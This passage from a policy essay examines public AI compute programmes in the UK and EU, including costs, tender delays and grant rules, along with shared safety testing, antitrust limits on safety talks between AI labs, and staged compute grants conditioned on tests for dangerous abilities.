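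The budget also looks too small for the newest hardware. The European Commission expects each site to cost at least €4–5 billion. At Bernstein's prices, 100,000 Blackwell chips in complete systems would cost $5.7 billion and the same number of Rubin chips $10.4 billion, excluding the building.

### The case against public compute

One objection is that public money ends up with the companies that already dominate the industry. *AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure*, a European Commission presentation (Ceccarelli, 2026), reports that nearly every AI chip in European data centers comes from a handful of suppliers outside the EU. In July, the UK's *Cloud access call* tried giving small companies up to £400,000 of credits with commercial cloud providers. At the November price, £400,000 would rent about nine H200s for a year.

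This objection matters less for a startup that builds models, because it gets the chips it needs whether the profit goes to Nvidia or to a European company. The UK is also trying to widen the choice of suppliers. The Cabinet Office announced in November that the UK's state fund had invested in Fractile, a British chip developer (*Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026). Public purchases would also do little to raise chip prices for everyone else, since 600,000 chips would be under 3% of the shipments JPMorgan forecast for 2027.

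The more serious problem is that gigafactories that European governments supported to help startups could spend their first years serving the startups' largest competitors. The tender lets large cloud companies sign up as anchor customers, and the services they sell from the sites may be exempt from the sovereignty conditions. Operators have good reason to want these customers, because one large contract brings a faster return than dozens of small ones. Bidders must show how they will broaden their customer base, but they can do so over time.

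The UK allocates public compute faster than one might expect. The *AI open access call* offered researchers and companies a total of 8 million hours on Isambard-AI, with up to 1.4 million per project. It closed on 17 July 2026, and projects could start 38 days later, from 24 August. Few companies could arrange a large private contract in that time. Each applicant reviews up to five competing proposals, and officials use a partial lottery to choose among the strong ones. But a startup that raises money just after a call closes has to wait for the next one, and officials can pause any project to make room for urgent national work.

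The call's cost-sharing rules may be a bigger obstacle. Suppose a small company wins 1 million hours to develop a product, and officials value them at $2 million. Compute can make up at most 45% of the project's eligible costs, so the company must find another $2.4 million. For earlier-stage research the limit is 70%, which reduces the company's share to about $0.9 million. These terms suit a startup that already has investors. The grants also cover only research and development, so the company must still rent chips at the market price to serve its users.

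The EU has been slower. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* reported that bidding would close on 12 November 2026, with winners due in early 2027 and sites running within 18 months of signing. In October, the deadline moved to 3 December because no bids had arrived, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The absence of bids by October is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since bidders for a multibillion-euro project rarely apply early. But EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) announced another extension in November and now also lists a date of 4 February 2027. A newcomer probably can't count on using a gigafactory before late 2028.

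Public machines also age, though not very fast. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world rankings between November 2025 and November 2026, and Dawn from 92nd to 117th. Upgrades can be cheap. £36 million paid for a sixfold expansion of Dawn with AMD chips, according to ITPro's *Dawn, one of the UK's most powerful supercomputers*. Many specialists also don't need the latest chips.

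The evidence that access helps is encouraging but limited. Salmon reports that in an official evaluation by the consultancy London Economics, about two-fifths of AIRR users said it had led to new innovations, products or services. Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects. The evaluation relied on users' own reports, and some users might have found other chips without the program. The UK's allocation method now makes possible a better test, which would compare startups that narrowly won the lottery with those that narrowly lost.

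A companion forecast by the consultancy Technopolis is much less useful, because at least one of two estimates in it must be badly wrong. Technopolis put the UK's current demand at 33–40 billion H100-hours a year and estimated that national programs meet about 15% of it. Meeting that demand would keep around four million H100s running continuously, at least a quarter of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The 15% share would be about a hundred times Isambard-AI's annual capacity.

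### Which safety costs can developers share?

Developers can share the work of building a safety test much more easily than the work of acting on its results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) offers free software called Inspect, which gives a model a set of tasks and any tools it needs, then scores the results. A startup can use Inspect to run tests that others have written instead of building its own system, but it still has to pay for computing and for someone who can tell whether a worrying score reflects a real problem.

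Test environments offer the largest savings. On the earlier estimates, a cyber range like AISI's Zero Energy takes about $830,000 of staff time to build, but if twenty developers shared one, each would pay only about $44,000, including its own runs. They couldn't all download it, because the solutions would soon end up in training data and spoil the test. A trusted host would need to keep the range secret and test each model itself. Relying on a single range also risks every developer missing the same dangers.

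Threat research is also expensive to produce but cheap to copy. For example, the AI Security Institute and the nonprofit SecureBio built a test of whether AI agents can recreate biological tools whose makers had withheld some details. The institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) says its biology team shares its findings directly with leading AI companies, British officials and allied governments. Smaller developers aren't on that list, although one of them could easily train a specialized biology model.

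Industry bodies have a similar gap. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and its members exchange information about threats and weaknesses in their models. Only companies that build frontier models can join, so other developers see only what the group publishes. A developer a few months behind the leaders could also benefit from the warnings members share privately.

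Independent evaluators, such as Irregular and the nonprofit METR, can spread the cost of their methods over many customers. Common audit standards would let them spread it further. A developer could then pay for one audit and show the same report to the state of Illinois, a bank and an insurer, each of which might otherwise want a different audit. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, already supports outside certification, but a company can pass by having good procedures even if nobody has tested its model for dangerous abilities.

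Each developer would still have to pay to protect its own model weights, investigate suspicious users and answer for its own incidents. It can borrow software for detecting misuse but has to run it on every request. Sharing users' conversations with competitors would create privacy problems. A developer that trains on a public machine depends partly on the host's security, which may be weaker if hundreds of research teams use the same system.

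Free testing would save a well-funded lab very little, because tests cost much less than a frontier training run. The savings could be significant for a university spin-off that trains one small model. For other small developers, the main benefit may be credibility. A bank has little reason to believe a new lab's description of its own safety work but might trust a result from AISI.

### Are safety talks between competitors legal?

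Companies that share safety work also have to consider antitrust law. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development.

The subscribers face a difficult case. American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and similar public statements by several executives aren't enough to prove one. Companies also have broad protection when they jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would limit competition. There is also little sign of a slowdown in the market. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same month, and Anthropic's token prices fell by almost half in the following months.

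A private agreement to delay new models would be much riskier legally, even if the labs wanted to prevent a disaster. In 1978, engineers defended a professional rule that stopped them from bidding against each other on price by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because antitrust law doesn't let competitors decide for themselves that competition is bad for the public.

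Joint testing is easier to defend under antitrust law, since it doesn't require anyone to charge more or release less. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A 1984 law also limits the damages companies can owe over joint research if they notify the government first. But the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, which made it less clear what is allowed.

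Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work didn't have to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Antitrust guidance seems better than a waiver for smaller developers too. Regulators could use it to approve exchanges of attack methods, test results and incident reports while warning companies not to discuss prices, customers or release dates. A waiver would give the leading labs more room to cooperate, and they could use it to exclude others. For example, they could persuade the large cloud providers to rent big clusters only to developers with a certain safety certificate, then design the certificate around their own procedures.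 A newcomer with an equally safe model might wait a year for approval. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring that any shared standard be open to every developer and that developers outside the leading labs have a say in it.

### Cheaper entry and dangerous abilities

With more developers, more companies might release a dangerous model or have one stolen. Suppose each developer has a 2% chance per year of losing control of its model weights, independently of the others. The chance of at least one loss in a year is then about 10% with five developers and about 40% with 25. Smaller companies may also have weaker security.

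This calculation overstates the danger from most newcomers, because stealing a model adds little risk if anyone can already download a better one. A startup with 1 million hours on Isambard-AI can't train a general-purpose model nearly as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Subsidizing compute for developers just behind the leaders is a greater concern, especially if they release their weights.

Biology is an exception because a specialized model can be dangerous without being large, so a limit based only on compute could miss it. The UK's open access call lists engineering biology and medical research among its priorities. Open models in this field are also difficult to make safe. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that removing sensitive data before training weakened the abilities they wanted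 to limit, but that further training that used little compute restored them.

Keeping newcomers out would leave decisions about powerful AI to a few companies, and it could deprive hospitals and small security firms of tools to defend themselves. Governments could instead allow wider entry and attach conditions to the compute they provide. Under the UK's published terms, Sovereign AI already carries out due diligence on startups, and reviewers of the open access call consider whether a project is ethical and responsible. Neither set of terms mentions a test for dangerous abilities.

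A public compute program could release each grant in stages. A startup granted 1 million hours might receive 600,000 at first, then have an outside team test the partly trained model before it gets the rest. The program could set aside another 20,000 hours for testing, so that the tests wouldn't use up the startup's training time. Projects in biology or cybersecurity would need a test whatever their size, while a company that transcribes speech could skip it. The tester would need a deadline, perhaps two weeks, because delays could themselves become a barrier.

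A developer could avoid these conditions by renting from a commercial cloud, so the conditions would mainly influence developers that can't easily afford to. Governments could go further at the gigafactories, because they will sign contracts with the operators before the chips arrive. Those contracts could require the same tests for any sufficiently large or sensitive training run at the site, whoever pays for it. If the rule covered only publicly purchased hours, a developer that failed the tests could rent private capacity in the same building.
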